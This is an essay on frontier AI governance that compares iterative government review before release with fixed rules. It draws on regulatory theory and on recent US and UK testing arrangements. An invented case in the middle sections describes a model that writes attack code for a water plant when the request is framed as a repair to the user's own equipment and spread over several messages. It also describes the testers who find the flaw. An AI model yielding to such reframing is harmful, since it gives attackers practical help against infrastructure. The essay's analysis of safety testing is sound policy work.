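# Iterative government review before release versus fixed rules for frontier AI safety

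## What is being compared

For most of the AI industry's short history, companies have judged for themselves whether their new models are safe enough to release. A government that wants a say in that decision can get one in two ways. Under iterative review, its officials examine a model alongside the developer before release, report what they find, and test again once the developer has fixed the problems. Under fixed rules, its legislature writes down in advance what every developer must do, and officials check that each of them has done it.

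The dispute is about frontier models, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines as general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable systems of the day. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract. Laws need a more precise definition, so they usually set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act, and was 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Compute is only a proxy for capability, as Schuett and colleagues point out, and capability is only a proxy for risk, so a threshold serves as a first filter for finding the models that need a full risk assessment. It is practical because a developer can count operations before training starts,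 when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, selects the models it covers by capability. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their hacking ability.

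A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before the developer puts it into use. A requirement to run one is *ex ante*, meaning it applies before any harm occurs, while lawsuits and fines mostly come after. A fixed rule is a requirement that lawmakers or regulators write in advance and that states what every developer it covers must do. "Test each model for dangerous capabilities using this protocol" is a fixed rule. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle (lawyers also say "standard"), a general aim that someone must interpret case by case. Schuett and colleagues treat rules and principles as the two ends of a spectrum, and think the right place on it can differ between requirements and change over time.

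Iterative review is a repeated exchange between officials and a developer over one model before release, through access, tests, findings, fixes and retests. It depends on discretion, which means that officials decide what "safe" means for a particular model, what to examine, what to demand and when to act. Its appeal is that testers can promptly investigate anything odd they notice, even if nobody foresaw the problem when drafting the law.

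### Why regulating is hard here

The developer knows far more about its model than the state does. Its staff chose the training data, watched the model improve and tried to break it, while a regulator usually begins with whatever account the company provides. Medicines regulators face a similar gap, but drugs are easier to study. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, scientists can test a drug as a single compound with a known formula, but a model's weights (the billions of numbers that encode what it has learned) produce different behaviour depending on further training, how people use the model and what other systems it connects to. A clean laboratory result therefore covers only some of the conditions the model will operate under.

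The regulator also has no settled method to borrow. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) examined each stage of ordinary risk management, from planning to mitigation, for places where it breaks down when the product is a frontier model. They found no stable scientific consensus and blame the pace of change. Most existing AI risk standards predate frontier models and deal with narrow systems built for one job. Even the practice of listing ways people might misuse a model is immature, and most organisations do not do it systematically.

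The pace of change is a separate difficulty. AI can gain a new capability within months of officials drafting a requirement, and people are bad at anticipating this kind of growth. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. They expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate, even compared with earlier emerging technologies, where regulation already had a patchy record.

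If a model helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm, though they never agreed to the release. Economists call this a negative externality. Schuett and colleagues add that the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. The threat of a lawsuit restrains a company only up to the value of what it has to lose, so the case for acting before harm occurs (*ex ante*) is much stronger for very large harms than for ordinary defective products.

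### Three choices that people often confuse

People who argue for "government review" or "clear rules" tend to conflate three choices that a legislature can make separately: how specific the requirements are, how often officials and developers meet, and who has the authority to stop a release. The table shows four arrangements that combine these choices differently.

| Arrangement | How specific is the requirement? | How often do official and developer meet? | Who can stop a release? |
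|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review without a veto (Executive Order 14409) | No stated level of acceptable risk | Over a period of up to 30 days, if the developer takes part | The developer |
| Compulsory review with a veto (draft SAFE AI Act) | Safety standards that the government would set | Continually, with government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |
| Rules requiring only publication (California's 2025 law comes close) | Specific about what to publish, with no limit on risk | Seldom | The developer |
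| Rules setting a pass mark (invented: refuse 99% of a fixed list of harmful requests) | A number on a named test | Once, when the developer submits its score | The law forbids release below the mark; regulators and courts enforce it |

The developer makes the final decision under both the voluntary review and the publication rules, although officials see a great deal of the company during the review and hardly anything of it under the rules. The draft SAFE AI Act, a bill before the US Congress, combines close contact with written standards, which many people assume to be alternatives. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal use and again before public release, and that the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A Senate draft from September 2026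 would impose a vaguer requirement, a general duty of care, but give the federal government equally strong power to stop unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The contact need not be with a government official. Under the MONITOR Act, another of the bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, a developer would need approval before release, but independent verification organisations would do the checking. The White House has moved in a similar direction without legislation. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor hired by the company may know the model as well as a government tester would, but have no power over its release.

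Authority is the hardest of the three to determine from a statute's text. Executive Order 14409 formally gives the government none. Developers may offer the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and section 3(c) bars reading the order as authorizing compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the obvious gaps: a big developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the access period might be too short to find the danger.

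The same briefing, dated 9 July, also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. In June the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The voluntary framework was not ready until August, so officials could evidently restrict a model without it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the finished framework voluntary "in name only". Outsiders have trouble checking this think tank's judgement because the White House did not publish the framework, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework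 covers.

A company that expects trouble if it refuses a request will treat it as an order, so the formal position in the last column of the table may not show who holds power in practice.

### One invented model, followed through both approaches

Suppose a company called Northgate has trained a new model, Heron, using 3 × 10^26 operations. Heron refuses direct requests for help with cyberattacks. But nobody at Northgate has noticed that Heron will write code for breaking into a water plant's control system if a user describes the attack as a repair to the user's own equipment and spreads the request over several messages.

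Under iterative review, Northgate first gives government testers Heron as customers would see it, a second version without safeguards, and the results of the company's own tests. The version without safeguards shows how much harm Heron could do if the safeguards failed. The testers run their standard questions and then improvise. In the second week, one of them tries the repair story, and it works in 40 of 50 attempts.

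They send the transcripts to Northgate. Its engineers reply that the code is too crude to damage a real plant. The testers consult a specialist in industrial controls, who disagrees. No written rule settles the matter, so the officials use their discretion and ask for a fix. Northgate adds a filter that reads the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. In a retest, the repair story works twice in 50 attempts, but a reworded version works 15 times. After Northgate repairs the filter, the reworded version fails in all 50 further attempts.

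It is now day 27. Fifty failed attempts in a row are good evidence, but weaker than they look. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. The officials have to say whether that is good enough. Unless they have a veto, Northgate can release Heron even if they say no.

Under fixed rules that require publication, Northgate's lawyers first compare Heron's 3 × 10^26 with the statute's threshold of 10^26 and conclude that the law covers the model. This takes an afternoon and involves no official. Northgate has already published the framework that the law requires, which names the dangers the company tests for and the results that would lead it to hold a model back. Its staff run those tests on Heron and find nothing alarming, but the tests do not include the repair story. They then publish a report and release the model.

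Four months later an outside researcher discovers the flaw. Northgate reports the incident, and the regulator asks for its records and compares them with the published framework. If Northgate skipped a test it had promised to run, it pays a fine. If it ran them all, it has broken no rule, even though the public used the flawed model for four months. A pass mark might not have helped either. Suppose the law required Heron to refuse 99% of 1,000 listed requests. Heron refuses 996 and passes, but the test misses the flaw because nobody who compiled the list thought of the repair story.

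This story makes review look better than it is, because one tester happened to have the right idea. If the team had spent its 30 days on biological weapons, Heron would have been released with the same flaw even though the government had examined it. Officials would also learn nothing about the model of a rival that never volunteered for review. The statute would still require that rival to publish the same framework and report as Northgate.

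### Four tests

Which approach is better depends on how each performs on speed, thoroughness, independence and fitness for catastrophic risk.

Speed here means both how long a developer with a finished model waits for an answer and how long the requirements take to catch up when the technology changes. An approach can be fast in one sense and slow in the other. Northgate's lawyers had their answer by evening, but the threshold they relied on might have been years out of date.

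Thoroughness is how much of the danger in a model the process would find, which depends on the testers' access, skill and time. Coverage also matters, because even an excellent examination of three companies' models would not find the dangers in a fourth company's.

A reviewer is independent if it would reach the same conclusion even when someone powerful wanted a different one. The usual worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency's decisions come to favour the industry it oversees, but pressure can also come from higher up in government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, formerly CAISI, is supposed to be an independent division of the department.

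Fitness for catastrophic risk is a stricter standard than the other three. A regulator of ordinary products can tolerate some failures, learn from them and tighten the requirements. But if a single release could cause mass casualties or irreversible damage, a good average record offers little reassurance. The test is whether the process can give strong enough grounds for believing that a model will not cause such harm, and whether anyone can stop the release in time when those grounds are missing. The purpose of a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, is to provide those grounds.

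## The case for close, repeated government review

Supporters of review argue that a company that will face the same officials again has a reason to be candid with them, and that officials who know the company can more easily tell a mistake from deliberate evasion. Scholars developed this idea into a theory, called responsive regulation, decades before frontier models existed. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) gave the theory its standard form in *Responsive Regulation*.

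The American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite hoped to settle a long dispute about how to get companies to obey regulations. Most academics who studied regulation thought that companies obey only under threat of punishment, while most regulators thought that persuasion works. Braithwaite had studied the regulation of coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, often by following inspectors around, and his fieldwork suggested that both sides were right, sometimes about the same person. A nursing home manager might care sincerely about the residents and still cut corners when money ran short. Threats insult a manager who is trying to do the right thing, but a manager who is trying to save money will take advantage of an inspector who never threatens.

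Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who drew on experience of American price controls in the Second World War. He estimated that about 20% of firms would comply with any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible.

### The enforcement pyramid

A responsive regulator starts with persuasion and escalates only if the company refuses to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite draw the stages as a pyramid, with each layer sized by the share of the regulator's work done at that stage. The last column of the table applies their example to Northgate, the fictional developer whose model, Heron, would write attack code for anyone who described the attack as a repair.

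| Level, from the base up | What the regulator does | What it could mean for Northgate |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Explains the problem and asks for a fix | Testers send their transcripts and discuss a filter |
| Warning letter | Puts the demand in writing | Northgate has 14 days to repair the filter |
| Civil penalty | Fines the company | Northgate pays for each week the flaw remains |
| Criminal penalty | Prosecutes | Executives who hid test results go on trial |
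| Licence suspension | Halts the business for a time | Heron goes offline until it passes a retest |
| Licence revocation | Ends the right to operate | Northgate may no longer offer frontier models |

When a company reforms, officials move it back down the pyramid and treat it as trustworthy again. Most cases should stay at the base, because a manager who can see the upper levels has good reason to settle early.

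The middle levels of enforcement matter as much as the top. An agency whose only power is to close a business can rarely use it. Taking a television station off the air over a modest breach would be politically impossible, and the station's owners know it. Similarly, when the law prescribes prison for every drunk driver, many police officers decline to make the arrest.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that it also helps for a regulator's pyramid of sanctions to be tall, with severe penalties at the top. A study of 96 Australian regulators by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found a group of agencies that hardly ever used their enormous powers. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks and seize gold, but in practice it relied on persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that such agencies can rely on persuasion because they have severe powers in reserve, though they concede that the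 data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite later qualified the claim in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014), because violence at the peak of a pyramid can be counterproductive.

A second pyramid applies to a whole industry, with self-regulation at the base. The next level is "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules and the government ratifies and enforces them. The third level is regulation by command, with punishment at officials' discretion, and at the top level punishment is automatic. An industry that wants to stay near the base has a reason to discipline its own members.

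Close contact also gives regulators information. Braithwaite saw safety directors at coal mines take the inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on a fix. In American and Australian nursing homes, nearly every inspection produced a useful tip from staff. Inspectors who acted like police officers learned little, but staff would also have had less reason to talk to an agency that never punished anyone.

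This part of the theory may transfer best to AI. The people most likely to know about a hidden weakness in a model work for its developer, and if the law requires only a published report, they have no inspector to speak to privately.

### The repeated game

In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz used game theory to explain why a regulator and a company might cooperate even if both are selfish. Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce his example of a factory that emits sulphur. If both sides cooperate, the agency overlooks technical violations, and the company spends $2 million on a cleaner production method that cuts its sulphur emissions by 100 tons a year. If they fight, the company spends $3 million on meeting the letter of the law and cuts emissions by only 75 tons.

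But each side can do better by cheating. If the company evades the law while the agency is flexible, it spends only $1 million, and the reduction falls to 50 tons. If the agency waits for the company to install the new method and then also demands the legally required equipment, the agency gets a reduction of 125 tons and the company spends $4 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate.

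Repetition can solve the dilemma. Suppose officials play tit-for-tat, which means that they cooperate in the first round and afterwards copy whatever the company did in the round before. The company's payoffs in any one round are:

- T = 5 if it evades while officials trust it (the temptation)
- R = 3 if it complies and they trust it (the reward)
- P = 1 if it evades while they punish it
- S = 0 if it complies while they punish it (the sucker's payoff)

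The company also has a discount factor, δ, the value it places today on one unit of payoff in the next round. With δ = 0.8, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 8 now.

If the company always complies, it receives R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it always evades, it receives T in the first round and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). It could also evade every other round, receiving T when it evades and accepting S in the next round to win back the officials' trust. That is worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

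For a company with discount factor δ, always complying is at least as good as always evading when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2. It is at least as good as evading every other round when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. The company keeps complying only if both conditions hold, which requires δ ≥ 2/3.

| Discount factor | Always comply | Always evade | Evade every other round |
|---|---|---|---|
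| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

The middle row describes a company that prefers complying to permanent conflict with its regulator, but does best by repeatedly cheating and then apologising.

The result assumes that the company and the agency may meet again. Scholz's discount factor combines impatience with the chance of another round. If a company values next round's money at 95% of today's but sees only a 70% chance of meeting the agency again, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, slightly too low for the result to hold. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a company that cares only about profit and meets the regulator once, like a foreign traveller who cheats customs.

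Close, repeated review looks promising for frontier AI, since a few companies release one model after another. Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies were more likely to regulate cooperatively when they oversaw few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired many of them from that industry. All four could be true of a frontier AI regulator, although Ayres and Braithwaite warn that the same conditions encourage regulatory capture. The weak point is that the agency may not last. The Trump administration has already renamed the American testing centre, and a company that expects a later administration to close it has less reason to build a relationship with it.

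Officials must also notice when a company cheats. Suppose they catch each evasion with probability q, and keep trusting the company when they miss one. With the payoffs above, the condition for steady compliance becomes q × δ ≥ 2/3. If officials catch only half of evasions, even a perfectly patient company will cheat. The case for friendly review therefore depends on testers who are good at detecting evasions.

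Finally, the punishment has to be severe enough to deter evasion. If it makes a round only one point worse for the company, then P is 4 and S is 2, and both fractions come to 2. No discount factor can be that high, so the company will evade however long the relationship lasts. The game also depends on everyone surviving a round in which the company cheats, which is a much bigger assumption for catastrophic risks than for sulphur.

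### How a principle can be clearer than a rule

In *Rules and Principles* (2002), Braithwaite argues that principles give more certainty than rules when the regulated conduct is complex and changing. Braithwaite therefore thinks critics of discretion are often wrong in their usual complaint that a company cannot know what the law requires until an official tells it.

A fixed rule works well for speeding because driving at 70 miles an hour means the same thing every year. It works less well for tax, where an adviser can read a detailed rule and design a transaction that falls just outside it. The legislature then adds another rule, and the adviser finds a gap between the two. After enough rounds, the tax code is enormous, but nobody can say with confidence how a court will treat the next scheme. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, calls this a game of cat-and-mouse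 and adds that inspectors who work from such rules concentrate on simple, visible violations and neglect the underlying problem. Where technology changes too quickly for detailed regulations to keep up, Braithwaite thinks regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion.

Northgate's case is similar. A rule that listed forbidden requests would be clear about those requests but would not apply to the repair story. The principle "a model must not give practical help with attacks on infrastructure" already covers it.

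It also invites an argument over what "practical help" means. Northgate's engineers, for example, argued that Heron's code was too crude to damage a real plant. Tax law has the same problem. Many tax systems back up detailed rules with general rules against abuse, which *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* considers arguably essential but notoriously difficult to apply. Braithwaite proposes combining broad principles with detailed rules that serve as illustrations, and Picciotto (2004) takes up this proposal for international tax in *Constructing Compliance*. A company can then see from the examples what officials expect, but cannot escape the principles just because its conduct differs slightly from an example.

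Repeated review should also help, because officials and companies that have argued over 20 cases will probably agree about the next one. But only the people who took part share this understanding. A start-up submitting its first model would have to guess at it, and so would a journalist trying to work out whether the officials had been too lenient.

### Evidence from Australian businesses

Most of the evidence behind responsive regulation concerns its components, such as how inspectors get information. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, noted that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. To make it testable, they separated it into two versions. In the "tit for tat" version, the regulator cooperates with firms that cooperate and punishes those that defy it. The "restorative justice" version puts more weight on dialogue and repairing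 harm.

The same two researchers, Parker and Nielsen, studied how large Australian businesses responded to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In one survey, they asked 999 of the country's largest businesses about their internal compliance systems, which the ACCC had encouraged and sometimes forced companies to adopt. In a related article on the theory itself, they compared businesses by how they saw the regulator. Seeing the ACCC as a threat had some influence on how a business managed compliance. Businesses that saw it as both strong and fair tended to have better compliance management and better attitudes towards compliance. This is roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite would predict, but only a minority of businesses saw the ACCC as a responsive regulator.

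This evidence is encouraging but not decisive. A business that already takes the law seriously may be more inclined to think its regulator fair, so causation could run the other way. The ACCC can also take companies to court, so the study tests an enforcement pyramid in which tougher sanctions are available.

*Responsive regulation (4)* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2020), a broader review of the evidence, reached no general verdict for or against the theory. It did find that front-line inspectors need guidance or training to handle their extra discretion. Without it, enforcement can become inconsistent and inspectors can show favouritism. Braithwaite, who is more confident, lists later studies on the web page *Responsive regulation* as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of how to deter corporate crime.

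### How American officials review models

The United States began reviewing frontier models by agreement in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI promised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

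On 5 May 2026 the government partly filled the second gap. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies with agreements to five. Officials had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI action plan. In Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the 2024 partnerships continued under updated memoranda.

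By then CAISI, the centre within NIST that does the testing, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI may continue to assess a model after release, and specialists from other parts of government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

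Classified testing is probably the best reason for governments to do this work themselves. A tester may need classified information to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous. Company staff usually lack that information, and a legislature cannot put it in a published rule. Government testers can question the model, see how close it comes to a dangerous answer, and tell the developer there is a problem without revealing everything they know. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", though the number of evaluations does not show how often this happened.

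The new agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering tighter oversight, including clearance of new models before release. This is consistent with Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, since an industry that might face compulsory clearance has more reason to make a voluntary arrangement work. But the timing alone does not show that the companies signed for that reason.

### Executive Order 14409

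Four weeks later, President Trump ordered officials to build a separate channel for models that are good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave them 60 days.

The first step is the classified benchmark, a hacking test that determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), makes the final decision instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The Commerce Department, which already had testers and agreements with five companies, is only consulted on the design.

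Next, a developer asks the government whether a model it is working on meets the definition. The developer may have no other way to find out. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) warns companies that the government may never disclose the threshold. By contrast, state laws in California, New York and Illinois use a published figure of 10^26 operations, which a company can check for itself. Secrecy may make the benchmark harder for a developer to game, but it also keeps companies from planning around it and outsiders from seeing whether officials apply it evenly.

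If the order covers the model, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The draft that Trump rejected in May would have required a 90-day review, according to The Next Web. Latham & Watkins point out that trusted partners get the model before the public does, so officials would see it earlier than in an ordinary pre-release test, perhaps while changes are still easy to make. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

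The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. The idea is to let defenders use a powerful hacking model before attackers can. In the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate.

The order rules out compulsory licensing, preclearance and permits, and the review it provides for is limited. Its benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order does not require developers to fix anything or officials to test the model again. Whether the process is iterative depends on the framework officials wrote afterwards.

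The US finished its plan for voluntary tests of AI models' hacking powers by the August deadline, according to a White House official, and discussions of the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News found that the plan was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not tell whether it provided for a second round of tests.

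### How Britain does it

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, works in a similar way. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without the power to require access to models. Developers grant access by agreement, on terms that can differ by company and model.

With that access, the institute can measure dangerous capabilities, try to get past a model's safeguards and give the developer its findings before release. It can also publish research and advise ministers. In late 2024 it joined its American counterpart in testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But the institute is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. The developer decides whether to release a model.

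### A pyramid without a top

This exposes the biggest weakness in the case for review as governments practise it. Responsive regulation relies on the threat of penalties to make persuasion work. A government that adopts the friendly meetings without the penalties has only the base of the enforcement pyramid. Braithwaite argues that if governments "lop the tops off the enforcement pyramids", both self-regulation and persuasion become less likely to succeed.

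UK AISI cannot itself punish a developer that refuses access or releases a model against the testers' advice, and the developer breaks no duty to the institute by doing so. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act 2023. But that law concerns harmful content on online services, and it gives nobody the power to punish a developer because its model failed a hacking test.

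In the United States, CAISI tests models by agreement, and Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for developers that decline. The order tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers, but this is aimed at hackers rather than developers. Section 5 leaves intact any powers that other laws give federal agencies, and the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models. The American enforcement pyramid therefore has some coercive power at the top and voluntary testing at the base, with almost nothing in between.

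Braithwaite's theory suggests that this is a bad design. Companies may doubt that officials would use such a drastic power over an ordinary failure, such as a filter that blocks an attack 90% of the time. If officials do use it without warning, the company learns little about how it should have behaved. Braithwaite's pyramid works by making the next enforcement step predictable, but developers in the United States have no published sequence of steps to consult.

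Supporters of voluntary review can reply that companies care about their reputations. Braithwaite's interviews with executives at companies that had been through scandals suggest that they valued a good name for its own sake. A testing body could use this concern by publishing its findings. But the 2024 agreements did not provide for publication, so they lacked the most obvious sanction for a body without legal powers.

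Bluffing can also work for a while. Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors, which Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, found that the fines available were trivial. The inspectors talked instead about the humiliation of a court appearance and gave the impression that enforcement, once begun, could not be stopped. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that this image would survive for long in a more litigious country, where one determined company could destroy it in court. Frontier AI developers could afford such a challenge.

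The best reply is that legislatures can add the missing levels. Several bills before Congress would do so, and the prospect of one passing may already encourage companies to cooperate. But anyone who makes this reply concedes a good deal to the supporters of fixed rules. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves insist that the law must limit the maximum penalty, specify which offences can carry it and preserve a right of appeal to independent courts. Officials may need discretion over what to test and when to escalate, but even in this theory they need written rules before they can punish anyone.

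## The case for fixed rules

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted written limits on how officials may punish a company. Supporters of fixed rules think the company's duties should be in writing too, and that a legislature should set them before officials and developers meet.

Without a written limit, reviewers can hold companies to different standards. Suppose Northgate's testers accept a filter that lets 6% of attacks through, because they have worked with the company's engineers for years and trust them to improve it. In the same month, different testers tell a start-up that 3% is too high. The start-up has grounds to complain, but it has never seen Northgate's results and cannot point to any document that states the acceptable figure. A written limit of 4% would apply to both companies, even if 4% were the wrong figure.

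American lawyers made this complaint long before anyone regulated AI. In 1973 an Oregon court barred the state's liquor commission from refusing further licence applications until it wrote rules explaining its vague "public interest" test. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) begins with this case and several like it. Diver writes that clear rules promote equality because they define which cases count as alike and separate the outcome from the person deciding.

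ACUS, the federal body that advises American agencies on procedure, took a similar view in the 1970s. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, to turn the policies behind its "no-action" process into rules as far as feasible. In that process, a company asks the commission's staff whether they would object to something it plans to do. The staff's habits then work like law, but only people familiar with those habits can know what the law is. Supporters of fixed rules fear that private meetings between AI testers and developers would create the same problem, and that a company might use them to trade a favour in one area for leniency in another.

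A legislature has to publish a bill, and anyone can object to it before it passes. Outsiders had no such chance with the White House's testing framework, which was still secret a month after officials finished it. Once a bill becomes law, courts can enforce it against both developers and officials. A judge can easily tell whether a company filed a report within 15 days, but would hesitate to overrule a government expert who thinks a model is too dangerous. Diver notes that American courts have been extremely deferential to agencies over the choice of penalty, where written standards tend to be vague.

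Fixed rules also benefit developers. A company commits money to a training run months before it has a finished model, and with a written rule it can find out at the start what requirements the model will have to meet.

### How precise a rule should be

These arguments assume that someone can write a good rule. Diver thinks a good rule should be transparent (everyone understands its words in the same way), accessible (people can apply it to a real situation without too much effort) and congruent (it produces the behaviour its author wanted).

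Diver's example is a rule, then in force in the United States, that commercial pilots had to retire at 60. The aim is roughly that pilots should retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. Diver compares three ways of writing this down, and the third column of the table adapts each to AI.

| Type of rule | Diver's version for pilots | An invented version for AI | Main weakness |
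|---|---|---|---|
| A single number | Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60 | Nobody may release a model trained with more than 10^27 operations | It stops many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying |
| A general aim | Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Nobody may release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | People disagree about what is unreasonable |
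| Detailed tables | Nobody may fly with certain combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on | Nobody may release a model with certain combinations of scores on 40 tests | It takes a lot of work to apply |

Exceptions help less than one might hope. If the authorities let healthy 60-year-olds keep flying, they have to define "healthy". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, and "able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes" is clear but has little to do with landing an aircraft.

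Whoever writes a rule has to give up some of one quality to get more of another, and Diver suggests choosing the version with the lowest total cost. That total includes the costs of noncompliance, of the rule catching the wrong cases or missing the right ones, and of the work of writing and applying it.

Whether fixed rules work best depends on the conduct being regulated. Diver expects clear, simple rules to work well against harmful acts that are easy to conceal, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. Failing to tell the government about an AI accident is also harmful and easy to conceal, so a fixed reporting deadline suits it. More flexible or intricate standards are better when misjudging a case has serious consequences.

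Licences tend to have vaguer standards than prohibitions. Diver thinks this is justified because an official who grants a licence has to predict how something large and complicated will turn out, and simple rules are prone to error in such predictions. Deciding whether Heron is safe to release requires the same sort of prediction, so Diver's analysis supports fixed rules for reporting, record-keeping and deadlines more than it supports a fixed test for release.

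It also predicts that legislatures will often choose vague wording, whether or not it makes for better law. The more people who have to agree on a text, and the more their values differ, the harder it is for them to settle on a number. Legislators who mean different things by "unreasonable risk" can still vote for the same bill.

### Counting the cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule in advance, while a standard leaves a judge or official to decide later what "reasonable" required in a particular case. Rules therefore tend to cost more to create, while standards cost more to apply, both for officials and for people trying to work out what they may do. A government pays to write a rule once but pays to apply a standard every time, so rules suit situations that come up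 often.

Iterative review is like a standard in this respect, although officials work out what the law requires before release instead of after an accident.

Suppose a rule costs R to write and r to apply to each model, while reviewing a model case by case costs s, which is more than r. For n models, the rule costs R + rn in total and review costs sn. The rule is cheaper when

n > R/(s − r)

where n counts only the models that arrive while the rule is still useful. To take invented numbers, let a testing rule cost $12 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each model, and let a review cost $500,000 per model. Then R/(s − r) is $12 million divided by $400,000, which is 30 models. Suppose also that developers produce ten models a year that the rule covers.

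| Useful life of the rule | Models | Cost of the rule | Cost of review | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 40 | $12m + $4m = $16m | $20m | The rule, by $4m |
| 2 years | 20 | $12m + $2m = $14m | $10m | Review, by $4m |

If the rule lasts half as long, review becomes the better choice, because the technology makes the rule obsolete before it has saved enough work to justify writing it. Frontier AI is an awkward fit for fixed rules because it changes quickly and only a few companies work at the frontier, so a rule would apply to few cases before it went out of date.

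A supporter of rules could object that nobody revising a rule starts from scratch. If each two-yearly revision costs $6 million, the rule costs $30 million over six years, the same as review, and $38 million over eight years, $2 million less than review. The comparison depends on how much of the old rule each revision can keep.

Kaplow would also count each time a company applies the law to itself. Northgate's lawyers might consult a clear rule for every version of Heron that the company's engineers consider releasing, and officials would never review most of those versions. Northgate is more likely to comply if its lawyers can find out cheaply what the law requires. A standard whose requirements become clear only after Northgate has acted will influence its decisions less.

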